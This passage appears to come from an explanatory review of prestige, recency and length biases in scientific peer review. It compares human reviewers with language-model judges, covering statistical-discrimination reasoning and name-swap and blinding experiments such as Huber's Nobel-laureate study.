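# Prestige, Recency and Length Biases in Judging Scientific Work, in Human Experts and Language-Model Judges

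## What counts as bias, and when a name, date or length is fair evidence

Prestige bias, recency bias and length bias are tendencies to judge research by its author's standing, its newness or its length, independently of its content. Most of the evidence concerns human experts, the researchers who advise journals and conferences on what to accept. Language models now do some of the same work. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such models may have substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer-science conferences. It also cites a randomized trial at a 2025 conference in which feedback from a model led 27% of reviewers to update their reviews. Whether models share these human biases is therefore a practical question, and answering it requires a definition of bias that applies to both.

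### Peer review and its blinds

When authors send a manuscript to a journal or conference, an editor may reject it at once (a desk rejection) or send it to other researchers in the field, who comment on its methods and conclusions and usually recommend a verdict. The editor then decides whether to accept it. Large machine-learning conferences divide the work slightly differently. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose complete review record is public, reviewers score each submission, and an area chair decides the cases that the scores don't settle. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, counted 10,416 such borderline papers among 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025.

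In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names and institutions, but authors don't learn who reviewed them. Most life-science disciplines use this system, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't see each other's names, but the editor usually still knows who wrote the paper. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, uses "triple-anonymous" for the rarer arrangement that also hides the authors' identities from the editor. Identities can still become known under any of these systems. For example, ICLR is double-blind but lets authors post a preprint under their own names before the decision, and an area chair may have come across it.

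A language-model judge is a language model asked to score, rank or review a piece of work. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five separate tasks that follow the stages of a journal's review. As editor, it gave a quality score from 1 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision on desk rejection. As specialist reviewer, it gave another quality score, written comments and a recommendation on rejection. Other researchers show a model two texts and ask which is better. Either way, the job is narrower than a human reviewer's. In the Howell set-up, each request stood alone, so the model had no rival submissions to compare and no memory of the last manuscript. An experimenter can have the same judge assess the same paper thousands of times, which no human referee would agree to do.

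### A definition of bias

Bias, here, is the difference in expected score when only the cue changes and the text stays fixed:

bias = expected score (text, cue A) − expected score (text, cue B)

The cue might be a university's name or a year of publication. The definition uses the word "expected" because people and models both give varying scores to the same text, so one pair of scores shows very little. Suppose a manuscript averages 6.4 from many reviewers who see a famous university's name on it and 6.0 from many others who see an obscure university's name. The bias is 0.4 points, whether or not anyone intended or noticed it.

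This is close to ordinary usage in the field. Howell and colleagues report that researchers commonly define review bias as a breach of impartiality, which they take to mean applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission. *Affiliation bias*, from Catalog of Bias, accepts that well-funded institutions may produce better research on average, and reserves the term for influence beyond real differences in quality. But *Bias in peer review* (Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2013) points out that any notion of bias presupposes an ideal of how reviewing should work, and that this ideal is open to question once it is stated. The definition above presupposes that the same text deserves the same score, and there is a respectable argument against that.

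Changing a text's length changes the text, so an experimenter testing for length bias has to hold the content fixed instead, for example by padding a review with sentences that add nothing. Someone has to decide that those sentences add nothing, which makes a length result easier to dispute than a result about names. Psychologists often use "recency" for the extra weight people give to whatever they read last, but here recency bias means a preference for work because it is newer, or because its label makes it look newer. An experimenter who always puts the newer paper second cannot distinguish this bias from an order effect, in which a judge prefers the second text because of its position.

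### The case for using the cue

A reader's judgment of a paper is noisy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which conferences had papers reviewed twice; these suggest that a large fraction of marginal decisions would change on a second reading. This noise gives readers a reason to consider other information, such as the author's affiliation, which is printed on the first page.

Economists worked out the logic for hiring. In the model that Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, took over from Edmund Phelps and analysed, an employer sees a worker's test score, which equals true skill plus random error, and also sees which group the worker belongs to. With normally distributed skill and error, the best estimate of skill is a weighted average. Put in terms of papers:

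estimate = (1 − w) × group mean + w × reading

w = quality variance / (quality variance + reading noise variance)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much readers can trust their own reading of a paper. When papers within a group differ a lot and readers are accurate, w is near 1 and the group mean hardly affects the estimate. As readers get closer to guessing, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the group mean.

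Suppose papers from two groups of institutions average 6 and 5, and both variances are 1, so w is one half. If a paper reads as a 6, its estimate is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.0 if it comes from the stronger group and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 if it comes from the weaker one. The reader has treated identical readings differently without making a mistake, because a good many of the weaker group's papers that read as a 6 are really 5s that were read too generously.

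More independent readings shrink the gap. The average of four has a noise variance of one quarter, so w rises to 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the four average 6, the estimates are 6.0 and 5.8. The gap shrinks this much only if the raw readings are pooled and the group mean is applied once. If four reviewers each mark the paper down for its origins and their scores are then averaged, the gap stays at 0.5, because averaging reduces the noise in their readings but keeps the adjustment they all made. An editor who treats that average as a raw reading and applies the group mean again widens the gap to 0.6.

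| How the verdict forms (readings average 6) | Stronger group (mean 6) | Weaker group (mean 5) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reading, group mean applied once | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Four readings pooled, group mean applied once | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Four reviewers each apply the group mean, then average | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, and the editor applies it again | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

So even someone who thinks affiliation is fair evidence should want only one person in the review process to use it, but ordinary single-blind review shows it to everyone.

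The formula can treat two groups differently even when their average quality is the same. Aigner and Cain also consider groups whose test scores are unequally reliable. Suppose both groups of papers average 5, but reviewers read one kind with a noise variance of 1 and the other, perhaps because its methods are unfamiliar, with a noise variance of 3. The formula then gives the reviewer's reading a weight of 0.5 for the familiar kind and 0.25 for the unfamiliar kind. A paper that reads as a 7 gets 6.0 if it is familiar and 5.5 if it is unfamiliar. Weak papers of the unfamiliar kind gain, because their scores are also pulled closer to the average.

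This defence applies only to accurate beliefs. Aigner and Cain assume that employers know the true group means, arguing that a firm that persistently overpays one group loses money to competitors that don't. They add that a lasting error about a group is analytically equivalent to a taste for discrimination. Referees don't face this competitive pressure. A referee who has overrated famous departments for thirty years suffers no penalty and will probably never discover the error.

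Dates and lengths fit the same formula, with "papers from this year" or "papers over thirty pages" as the group. The cue counts as evidence only if the groups differ in average quality and the reader can learn something from it that they missed in reading the paper. This can happen with dates, as when a reader who has not followed a field sensibly discounts an old estimate because they suspect better data have appeared since. If the question is what the current best estimate is, the date is part of the content. Length is weaker evidence. It is informative mainly to someone who skimmed, since a reader who finished the paper has already seen what the extra pages contain.

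### Accuracy and impartiality

The dispute over prestige is largely between two standards that no reviewer can meet at once. Accuracy requires estimates to be as close to true quality as possible, and impartiality requires equal treatment for equally good papers. The formula meets the first standard, since all papers with an estimate of 5.5 have the same average true quality, whichever group they come from. But it doesn't treat equally good papers equally. As Aigner and Cain derive, a paper whose true quality is 6 gets an average estimate of 6.0 if it comes from the stronger group and 5.5 if it comes from the weaker one. If the editor accepts everything above 5.75, a paper from the weaker group needs a reading above 6.5 to get in, while one from the stronger group needs a reading above 5.5.

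In this example, judging without the group label reduces accuracy only slightly. With two groups of equal size, a reader who cannot see the group and uses the common average of 5.5 has a mean squared error of about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a reader who sees it. With four pooled readings, the errors are 0.21 and 0.20, so the label helps less when the reading is more careful.

Heesen reaches a similar split from a different starting point. He models an editor who wants only to publish the best papers. She knows the average quality of some authors' work, but for strangers she knows only the average of the whole field. The two groups of authors are equally good. Heesen proves that whenever the journal accepts fewer than half its submissions, the editor will accept more papers from the authors she knows, and those papers will be better on average, because she can tell which of those authors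 are strong. Readers gain, but Heesen still concludes that she wrongs the authors she doesn't know and that the journal should hide all names from her. He doubts that readers gain in mathematics and parts of the humanities.

*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a short reply, gives a numerical example of the model. With every variance set to 1 and a demanding threshold, the editor accepts 5.1% of papers by authors she knows and 4.2% of papers by strangers. The reply proposes more reviewing for strangers' papers. If these go to two reviewers and familiar authors' papers go to one, both acceptance rates are 4.2%, and the editor discards no information. The reply concedes, however, that few real editors know their colleagues' average quality as well as the model requires. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) makes a similar argument about lending. In its model, hiding group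 membership does not reduce the disparity, but more precise signals about the lower-scoring group can remove it.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared borderline ICLR papers with the same reviewer scores and found that area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points where none had. In a stricter test that shuffled the prestige labels, the 2019–2025 gap was indistinguishable from chance, but the 2.8-point gap at the 2026 conference was not. The 2026 result makes the effect fairly credible, though small.

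If the chairs had held outsiders to a higher bar, the outsiders' accepted papers should have done better afterwards, because only the stronger ones would have got in. Instead, those papers had somewhat fewer later citations, and the rejected papers showed no sign of hidden merit. Ibrahim and colleagues think the pattern fits chairs who treat a revealed institution as a hint about quality, and they note that this kind of test would not detect the use of an accurate hint. They also note that double-blind review is meant to exclude such hints even when they are accurate. A conference that adopts it has chosen impartiality, at least until the decision is made and authors' names become visible again. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) presents a formal model of blind review in which reviewers do not see an author's pedigree, but the market for papers does and values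 each paper accordingly.

Howell and colleagues tested language models by attaching randomly chosen institutions to identical manuscripts. Because the institution carried no information about the work, they infer that a model which responds to it is using a status marker rather than evidence. The experiment proves less than they suggest, because the judge doesn't know that the names are random. Even a perfectly rational judge with a noisy reading of the manuscript would respond to the name if, in its experience, affiliation and quality go together. An experiment with random names can establish that a judge is partial, but testing whether that partiality makes it less accurate on real submissions requires real submissions with real authors and an independent measure of how good the submissions are.

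### Where the group mean comes from

The formula takes the group mean as given, but that mean comes from people's earlier judgements. *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias* (2019) treats membership of a prestigious group as a second opinion, since another evaluator once ranked this person highly. That opinion is useful if the earlier evaluator looked at the work, but less so if they also went by reputation, because it then partly repeats the opinions of others.

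The sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is the best-known account of how this happens. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton described how eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their contributions while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. He named the effect after the line in Matthew's gospel that says more will be given to those who already have. It was clearest in joint papers and in discoveries that two people made independently, because the scientists had done the same work. The laureates' accounts are more credible than those of the scientists who lost out would have been, because the laureates were describing a process that benefited them.

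Part of Merton's explanation is that scientists can't read everything, so they use signs such as the author's name to choose what to read. In an American Psychological Association study he cites, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of articles. A reader who expects a famous physicist's paper to be important also reads it with special care, gets more out of it, and so finds the expectation confirmed. In the formula, this careful reading lowers the noise for famous scientists, while a brilliant paper by an unknown scientist is read hurriedly, so the reader's estimate of it is pulled back towards the average.

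Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes a process he called cumulative advantage. Early recognition brings a post at a strong institution, and with it equipment, assistants, time and able colleagues. These make good work easier, and good work brings more recognition. Merton thought the system favoured people who show promise early, so that those who would have matured late drop out before anyone can see what they might have done. Advantage is also concentrated in a few universities. Zuckerman found that 49% of the future American laureates who worked in universities had done their prizewinning research at five of them, which employed less than 3% of the country's faculty.

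The loop creates real differences, so a famous affiliation is some evidence about a paper, but it also distorts the records anyone would use to estimate how strong that evidence is. Merton cites a study by Stephen Cole, who found that among physicists' papers that later proved about equally cited, those by authors with greater reputations had picked up citations sooner. An evaluator who checks a belief in famous departments against early citation counts will therefore find it confirmed even if the papers were no better. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in interpreting the lower citation counts of the outsiders' papers at ICLR.

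Merton had little evidence about reviewing itself beyond anecdote, and he said so. His best story is about Lord Rayleigh, whose name had somehow come off a manuscript he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

### How a model could acquire a human bias

A language model has no career and no colleagues to impress, but it could pick up a human bias by at least three routes.

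The most obvious source of this bias is association in the training text. A model learns from writing in which the names of a few universities often appear alongside prizes, discoveries and praise. Those associations can then affect its judgment when one of the names appears at the head of a manuscript. Howell and colleagues favour this account, and supported it by having a related model invent CVs for their fictitious authors. Accurate reports of who won which prizes would be enough to produce the bias, even if the training text contained no biased reviews.

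After the initial training, developers commonly have people compare or grade a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people liked. Whatever swayed the raters therefore also affects the model. Raters compare longer and shorter answers all the time, so if they tend to reward the longer one, the model can learn directly that longer is better. Prestige bias is learned less directly, because few raters grade a verdict on a physics paper with the author's name attached. Training on human ratings can also remove a bias. Howell and colleagues suggest that it has reduced models' responses to an author's gender and race, but that nobody has used it to reduce their responses to institutional status.

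An automatic reviewer can acquire bias most directly by imitating past reviews, when a developer trains it on old manuscripts and the scores people gave them. If the reviewers saw names and let them affect their scores, and the names are in the training data, the model will learn to do the same. Deleting the names helps only in part, since topic, writing style and the scale of the experiments can also hint at a wealthy laboratory. How much bias there is to copy depends on the archive. At ICLR, reviewers' scores for borderline papers differed by only about 0.02 standard deviations between prestige groups, which was not significant after statistical correction, and the gap arose in the area chairs' decisions. A model trained on those scores would therefore have almost no prestige bias to imitate, while one trained on the decisions would have a little.

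If a model favours famous institutions, as people do, that is only weak evidence that it learned the bias from people. A judge that responds to prestige at all must lean either towards it or against it, so agreement in direction is not much of a coincidence. Any noisy judge that has learned a real correlation between affiliation and quality will lean towards prestige, by the formula above, even if it has never been exposed to biased human judgements. A model may also have quirks of its own that favour prestige, such as a general tendency to score a text higher when a familiar name appears next to it.

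It would be stronger evidence if the human and model biases were similar in size, but testing this requires people and models to judge the same manuscripts under the same names. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers in their experiment, and they say they cannot tell whether their model amplifies, mirrors or weakens the human pattern. Even a close match would not show how the model acquired the bias. Finding that out would require training two models that differ in only one ingredient, such as whether their training data include the archive of past reviews, and comparing their biases.

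## Experiments that change the author's name on one manuscript

A name swap is the most direct test of prestige bias in people. An experimenter randomly assigns reviewers to see the same manuscript under different names, then compares their verdicts. Because the text is the same, better work by better-known authors can't explain a gap between the groups. Each reviewer usually sees only one version, since anyone who saw two would realise what the experimenter was testing. A name swap can therefore measure bias across a group of reviewers but not identify which of them were biased.

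### Published articles under invented names

In the best-known early attempt, published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the 12 respected American psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The study had no random assignment. Each article originally had at least one author from a prestigious department, and Peters and Ceci replaced the authors with fictitious people at fictitious institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. According to All About Work's *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?* (2013), they also slightly changed the titles, abstracts and opening paragraphs to make the articles harder to recognise.

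Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed a resubmission, which took three articles out of the experiment. The journals rejected eight of the remaining nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication, often for what they called serious methodological flaws.

Peters and Ceci had no control group, however. They would have needed to resubmit similar articles under the original names, or under other names from equally prestigious departments, to learn how many of the nine the journals would have rejected anyway. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they rejected papers at random at that rate, the chance of rejecting at least eight of nine would be about 44%. If each previously accepted article had an even chance of being accepted again, it would be about 2%. The result is therefore either unremarkable or quite striking, depending on how consistent the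 journals' decisions were, which Peters and Ceci didn't measure.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, make the same point about randomness and raise other objections. Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names and institutions together, and they replaced real universities with invented non-academic institutions. A referee might distrust an unknown "center for human potential" without having any view about ordinary universities. The field may also have moved on, so that the work was no longer new when it was resubmitted. This last objection seems weakest to me, because the referees complained about methods, and a method doesn't become seriously flawed in two years. Still, the experiment is better evidence that peer review is unreliable than that it favours prestige.

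### Famous names against no names

Later experimenters added the missing control by randomising. In *Do physicians judge a study by its cover?*, Christakis, Saint and colleagues (2000) tested the effect of the journal's prestige rather than the author's. They asked internists (specialists in internal medicine) to read an article and an abstract from either the highly prestigious *New England Journal of Medicine* or the much less prestigious *Southern Medical Journal*. Some questionnaires named the source and others left it out. Of 399 eligible doctors, 264 replied. Their ratings of quality, methods, significance and likely effect on their practice made up a 20-point score.

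Naming the *New England Journal* raised the score by 0.71 points for the article and 0.50 for the abstract. Naming the *Southern Medical Journal* lowered the scores by 0.12 and 0.95, respectively. All four differences are in the direction a prestige bias would predict, but their 95% confidence intervals all include zero. The interval for the *New England Journal* article runs from −0.44 to 1.87, so an effect of up to about 9% of the scale remains possible. Training in epidemiology made no meaningful difference. Christakis and colleagues conclude that any bias is probably small when physicians read carefully. That condition matters because, in Merton's account, prestige has much of its effect earlier, when people choose what to read.

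Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a test closer to real reviewing. Between June 2014 and August 2015, they sent a fabricated manuscript about team training in the operating room to reviewers at the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. One version listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, from prominent institutions, as the authors, and the other listed no names. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

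Only 119 reviewers returned reports, 62 who saw the authors' names and 57 who didn't, so a 95% interval around that 19-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 33 points. Okike told Retraction Watch (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016) that reviewers who saw the names also gave ratings about one point higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories, including methods.

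Okike's team had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript, expecting reviewers to read work by eminent authors less critically and miss more errors. Both groups found the same number. This is weak evidence that they read equally carefully, because the average reviewer found fewer than one error, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The journal warned reviewers that a study would take place within the coming year and let them opt out, but didn't tell them which paper it involved. According to MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, a copy of the trial's registration, the team chose not to register the study in advance so that reviewers wouldn't hear of it. This secrecy made reviewers more likely to behave naturally, but it also means that no public record from before the data collection specifies the main outcome.

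A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch interview pointed out that Okike never tried the names of less well-known surgeons. Reviewers may be harsher on any paper without names, in which case an obscure author's name would have helped too. Separating the effect of fame from the effect of having any name at all takes at least three versions of the manuscript, one with famous names, one with obscure names and one with no names.

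### One finance paper in three versions

Huber and colleagues used three versions of a real, unpublished manuscript on why markets for resellable assets are unstable. Its authors, Vernon L. Smith and Sabiou Inoua, both worked at Chapman University in California. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42 citations. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name, and any name shown was listed as the corresponding author. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers couldn't identify its authors by searching for its title.

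The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript, offering the journal's usual $50. The experimenters wanted to measure separately whether an author's name changes people's willingness to review and whether it changes their verdict. These effects are easy to confuse because an invitation that names a laureate may attract admirers, whose kinder reports would then look like an effect of the name on judgement.

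Huber and colleagues solved this by using five groups:

| Invitation | Manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No name | Inoua | 101 | 65% |
| No name | No name | 110 | 48% |
| No name | Smith | 102 | 23% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% |

The experimenters assigned reviewers to groups once, before sending any invitations, and did not randomise them again after they accepted. The first three groups remained comparable because everyone in them received the same anonymous invitation, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to review. The experimenters also assigned whole institutions instead of individuals, so that colleagues in different groups could not compare what they had been sent. Of the reviewers who consented and received the manuscript, 77% to 79% in each of these three groups submitted a report, so there is little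 sign that seeing a particular name made reviewers drop out.

Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant, so only Smith's name had a detectable effect. More researchers therefore agree to review a famous author's paper, which may also speed up the review.

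The effect on reviewers' recommendations was much larger. With anonymous invitations, Smith's name cut recommendations to reject by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised them by 17. Acceptance or minor revision was recommended by 59% of reviewers under Smith's name, 24% under no name and 10% under Inoua's. Rejection matters a great deal at this journal because it later published 93% of the manuscripts it sent back for revision from 2018 to 2020. If an editor asked two independent reviewers and invited a revision only when neither recommended rejection, the paper would get that invitation 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% under no name and 12% under Inoua's, based on the rejection rates in this experiment.

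Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, including whether its organisation and its figures and tables were appropriate, and Smith's name improved the answers to all of them. An author's record might help a reviewer guess whether a hard-to-check model is sound, but it is hard to defend as evidence about organisation and figures, which reviewers can see for themselves. Huber and colleagues think the cause could plausibly be a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything they do, though they acknowledge that their data can't test this. They consider personal loyalty unlikely, since few of the reviewers would have known Smith and none could win favour with an anonymous report.

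The 65% figure may overstate the penalty that unknown authors face in practice. When the invitation named Inoua, only 52% of reviewers recommended rejection, close to the 48% for the anonymous paper. The people who agreed to review an unknown author's work seem to have been more lenient, which offset much of the penalty. But the remaining gap of about 4 points has a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 17, so a substantial penalty may remain. Smith's advantage did not depend on who agreed to review. It was 26 points when the invitation was anonymous and 29 when it named him.

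One weakness is that reviewers knew they were in a study. European data-protection law and university ethics rules required their consent, so the researchers told them on a web page that their reports would also be used in research on peer review, but did not explain the design. About 81% of those who had accepted the invitation to review consented. Knowing they were being studied might have made reviewers more careful to be fair, which would have shrunk the effect. It seems less likely to have produced a 43-point gap between the two names.

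### What one paper and two names can establish

With 313 reports in the three main groups, chance is not a serious explanation for the results. But all of those reports concern one paper. If the effect of a name varies from paper to paper, the uncertainty in an estimate of the average effect is roughly:

error variance = variance between papers / number of papers + variance between reviewers / number of reviewers

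Recruiting more reviewers reduces the error from sampling reviewers, but not the error from testing only one paper. Suppose a famous name gives finance papers an average advantage of 15 points, with a standard deviation of 10 across papers. An experiment on one paper could then easily find an advantage of 26, even with a million reviewers.

Verdicts on this paper may have been unusually sensitive to the author's name. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so a small influence in either direction could change many verdicts. The name would probably matter less for a paper that nearly everyone considered excellent or hopeless. The abstract also questions standard financial theory and calls for a different framework, which reviewers may accept from a laureate but find presumptuous from a beginner. A routine statistical study would give them less reason to treat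 the two differently.

The two names differ in more than fame. Huber and colleagues point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so discrimination by skin colour could have contributed. Reviewers may also have drawn conclusions from the names about nationality or native language. Smith is known for his research on experimental markets, so his name signals expertise in this subject as well as general eminence. Palan's slides in *What's in a name?* mention that Inoua had been Smith's PhD student. A reviewer who looked Inoua up and learned this might have rated the paper more highly, which would have narrowed the gap.

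The anonymous version helps to separate these possibilities. Prejudice against Inoua could explain some or all of the 17-point penalty, but it can't explain why the version with Smith's name did 26 points better than the anonymous one. That advantage is the stronger evidence of prestige bias. But Smith is a Nobel laureate, and few authors are nearly as famous. The experiment doesn't measure how much a full professor gains over an assistant professor, a far more common comparison.

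### Universities' names on abstracts

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, tested more ordinary differences in author affiliation. They analysed ratings by 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health. Each participant read one abstract from their own discipline, with an affiliation randomly chosen from three types: a leading American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in a country with less standing in science. The lower-status universities were all active in research. The team preregistered its sampling and analysis plan.

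Participants rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total score between 4 and 20. Average scores did not differ significantly in any discipline. When Nielsen and colleagues combined all six disciplines, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out differences larger than about 0.28 points in either comparison. They also asked whether participants would open the full text and whether they would accept the abstract for a talk at a selective conference. In all, two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. In one of the two, political scientists were less likely to accept the abstract from the more prestigious American university, the opposite of a prestige bias.

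The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects, which makes this much stronger evidence than a simple failure to find one. The results were similar among participants who could correctly answer a question about the affiliation afterwards, so a failure to notice it probably doesn't explain them. Participants' own status and their belief in the fairness of peer review made no detectable difference either.

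The sample is the weakest part of the study by Nielsen and colleagues. They emailed more than 95,000 scientists and estimate a response rate of about 7%. People prone to status bias may have been less willing to answer a survey from two Danish universities, and some participants may have guessed the purpose when they saw a name like Harvard. However, low participation by itself doesn't make a large bias disappear. Huber's sample was also selective, with about 16% of the invited researchers submitting a report, and that study still found a large bias.

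Nielsen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that changed the authors' country on abstracts and also found little effect. In one, 899 American public-health professors each rated four abstracts. They were more likely to recommend one of the four to a colleague when it came from a high-income country rather than a low-income one, but the results for the other three were inconclusive, and ratings of the strength of the evidence didn't change. In the other, 347 English clinicians rated abstracts as slightly more relevant, and were slightly more willing to recommend them, when they came from a high-income country.

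### Why the results disagree

The sizes of these effects are easier to compare on one scale. Cohen's d expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread between individual judgements, with 0.2 conventionally small and 0.8 large. For yes-or-no verdicts, a standard approximation is:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Approximate d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
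| Okike and colleagues | Two eminent surgeons or no names | Recommend acceptance | 0.6 |
| Huber and colleagues | Smith or no name | Avoid rejection | 0.6 |
| Huber and colleagues | No name or Inoua | Avoid rejection | 0.4 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Higher- or lower-status affiliation | Open full text, or accept for conference | Between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Higher- or lower-status affiliation | Total abstract score | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |

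The surgeons in Okike's experiment and the laureate in Huber's had similar advantages over an anonymous author, although the estimate for the surgeons is imprecise. Sampling error can't explain the difference between those figures and Nielsen's, so the experiments must differ in some way.

The most likely explanation is that the cues differed in strength. Harvard employs many people, so its name is weak evidence about any one of them, while a Nobel laureate's name identifies one person with a known record. Huber and colleagues kept the university constant and still found a large effect, so an author's personal reputation can affect judgments independently of the institution. Nielsen's lower-status universities were also respectable, whereas Peters and Ceci used institutions that no referee could have heard of.

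Nielsen's participants also read an abstract, while Huber's and Okike's read a whole paper. An abstract leaves more gaps than a paper, so if reviewers used prestige only to fill gaps in their own reading, the results should have been the opposite. Christakis and colleagues had the same doctors read an article and an abstract, and found no clear effect of the journal's name on either. The length of the text doesn't look like the main reason for the disagreement, though Christakis's intervals are too wide to settle it.

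The stakes also differed. A real editor used the reports on the Smith and Inoua paper in deciding whether to publish it, while Nielsen's participants had nothing to decide. Nielsen and colleagues accept that effects could be larger in real reviewing, but they could also be smaller. A reviewer with a real decision to make might read more carefully and rely less on the name, or might rely on it more for fear of wrongly rejecting a laureate's paper.

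Some evidence suggests that stakes matter. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) examined real submissions to the American Heart Association's annual meeting, which switched from showing authors' names to hiding them. Nielsen and colleagues report that American abstracts, and those from highly prestigious American institutions, had a larger advantage when reviewers could see the names. So affiliations may influence judgements of abstracts when conference places depend on those judgements. But the study compared abstracts from different years and did not test the same abstract under different names.

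However, people do respond to labels in hypothetical exercises. In an experiment described by NEJM Clinician, 269 internists read abstracts about imaginary drug trials, and the researchers randomly varied the stated source of funding. The internists rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous and, MDedge reports, were half as inclined to prescribe the drugs as when the US National Institutes of Health had paid for the trial. A label can evidently have an effect even when the stakes are low and the texts are short. But doctors may have regarded funding as a legitimate reason for doubt, and felt less comfortable marking down a university.

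Cue strength best fits all of these findings, though stakes plausibly matter too. A proper test would have to vary the two separately, for example by putting both famous people and famous universities on the same papers, in real reviews and in a survey.

### Why there are so few of these experiments

An experiment that changes the author's name on one manuscript can require many reviews. Huber and colleagues collected 534 reports on a paper that would normally need two to four. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals usually forbid authors from submitting a paper to several places at once, and that real decisions affect careers too much for experimenters to alter them freely. Researchers therefore tend to study one journal or conference at a time, and their results can conflict. Fabricating a manuscript avoids risking a real author's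 career, but it takes up reviewers' time on research that never happened.

Hiding authors' names is more practical than replacing them, and it lets experimenters study many real papers. A trial at the WSDM 2017 computer-science conference used this method on 500 submissions. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) described a field study that compared reviews with and without authors' names and found mixed results. Neither study put a different author's name on the same work, so neither replicates Huber's experiment. Language models make such replication much easier, and Howell and colleagues could vary the names on a whole set of manuscripts.

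The randomised experiments also didn't test desk rejections, in which editors turn down a manuscript before it reaches reviewers. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (2026) analysed submissions to *Science* and found that editors' choices about which manuscripts to send out for review correlated strongly with institutional prestige. After adjustment for other recorded characteristics, the most elite institutions had nearly twice the advantage of middle-ranking ones. This isn't proof of bias, because the manuscripts may have differed in quality.

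## Trials and rule changes that hide authors' names

Acceptance records at other journals leave the same doubt as those at *Science*. From 1948 to 1956, *The Physical Review* accepted about 91% of papers by physicists in the foremost departments and 72% of papers from other universities, according to figures cited by Snodgrass, in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (2006). Referees may have favoured the famous departments, or those departments may have sent better papers. A journal can start to separate the two explanations by hiding authors' names from some referees and checking how much the gap shrinks:

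effect of names on the gap = (gap when reviewers see names) − (gap when they don't)

Suppose reviewers who see names recommend 50% of papers from famous departments and 30% of the rest, while reviewers who don't see names recommend 42% and 30%. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, so the names account for 8 points and something in the papers accounts for the other 12.

Hiding names lets researchers study hundreds of real papers whose authors' conference places or publications depend on the result. A name-swap experiment, such as Huber's with a Nobel laureate, usually covers only one or a few manuscripts. But real names aren't assigned to papers at random, so famous and obscure authors may also differ in topic, style and resources. Reviewers also sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous paper, which usually makes the measured effect too small.

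What a study can show also depends on what the researchers compare. Some trials send every paper both to reviewers who see the authors' names and to reviewers who don't. Others hide the names on half the papers and compare the two halves. After a rule change, researchers can only compare papers from different years, and other things have usually changed between those years too.

### Who lost at the American Economic Review

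For two years from 1987, the *American Economic Review* assigned every other paper it received to double-blind review. Snodgrass reports that an editorial assistant removed the author's name and affiliation from the title page and usually checked the first page for other clues. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that the trial covered 1,498 papers.

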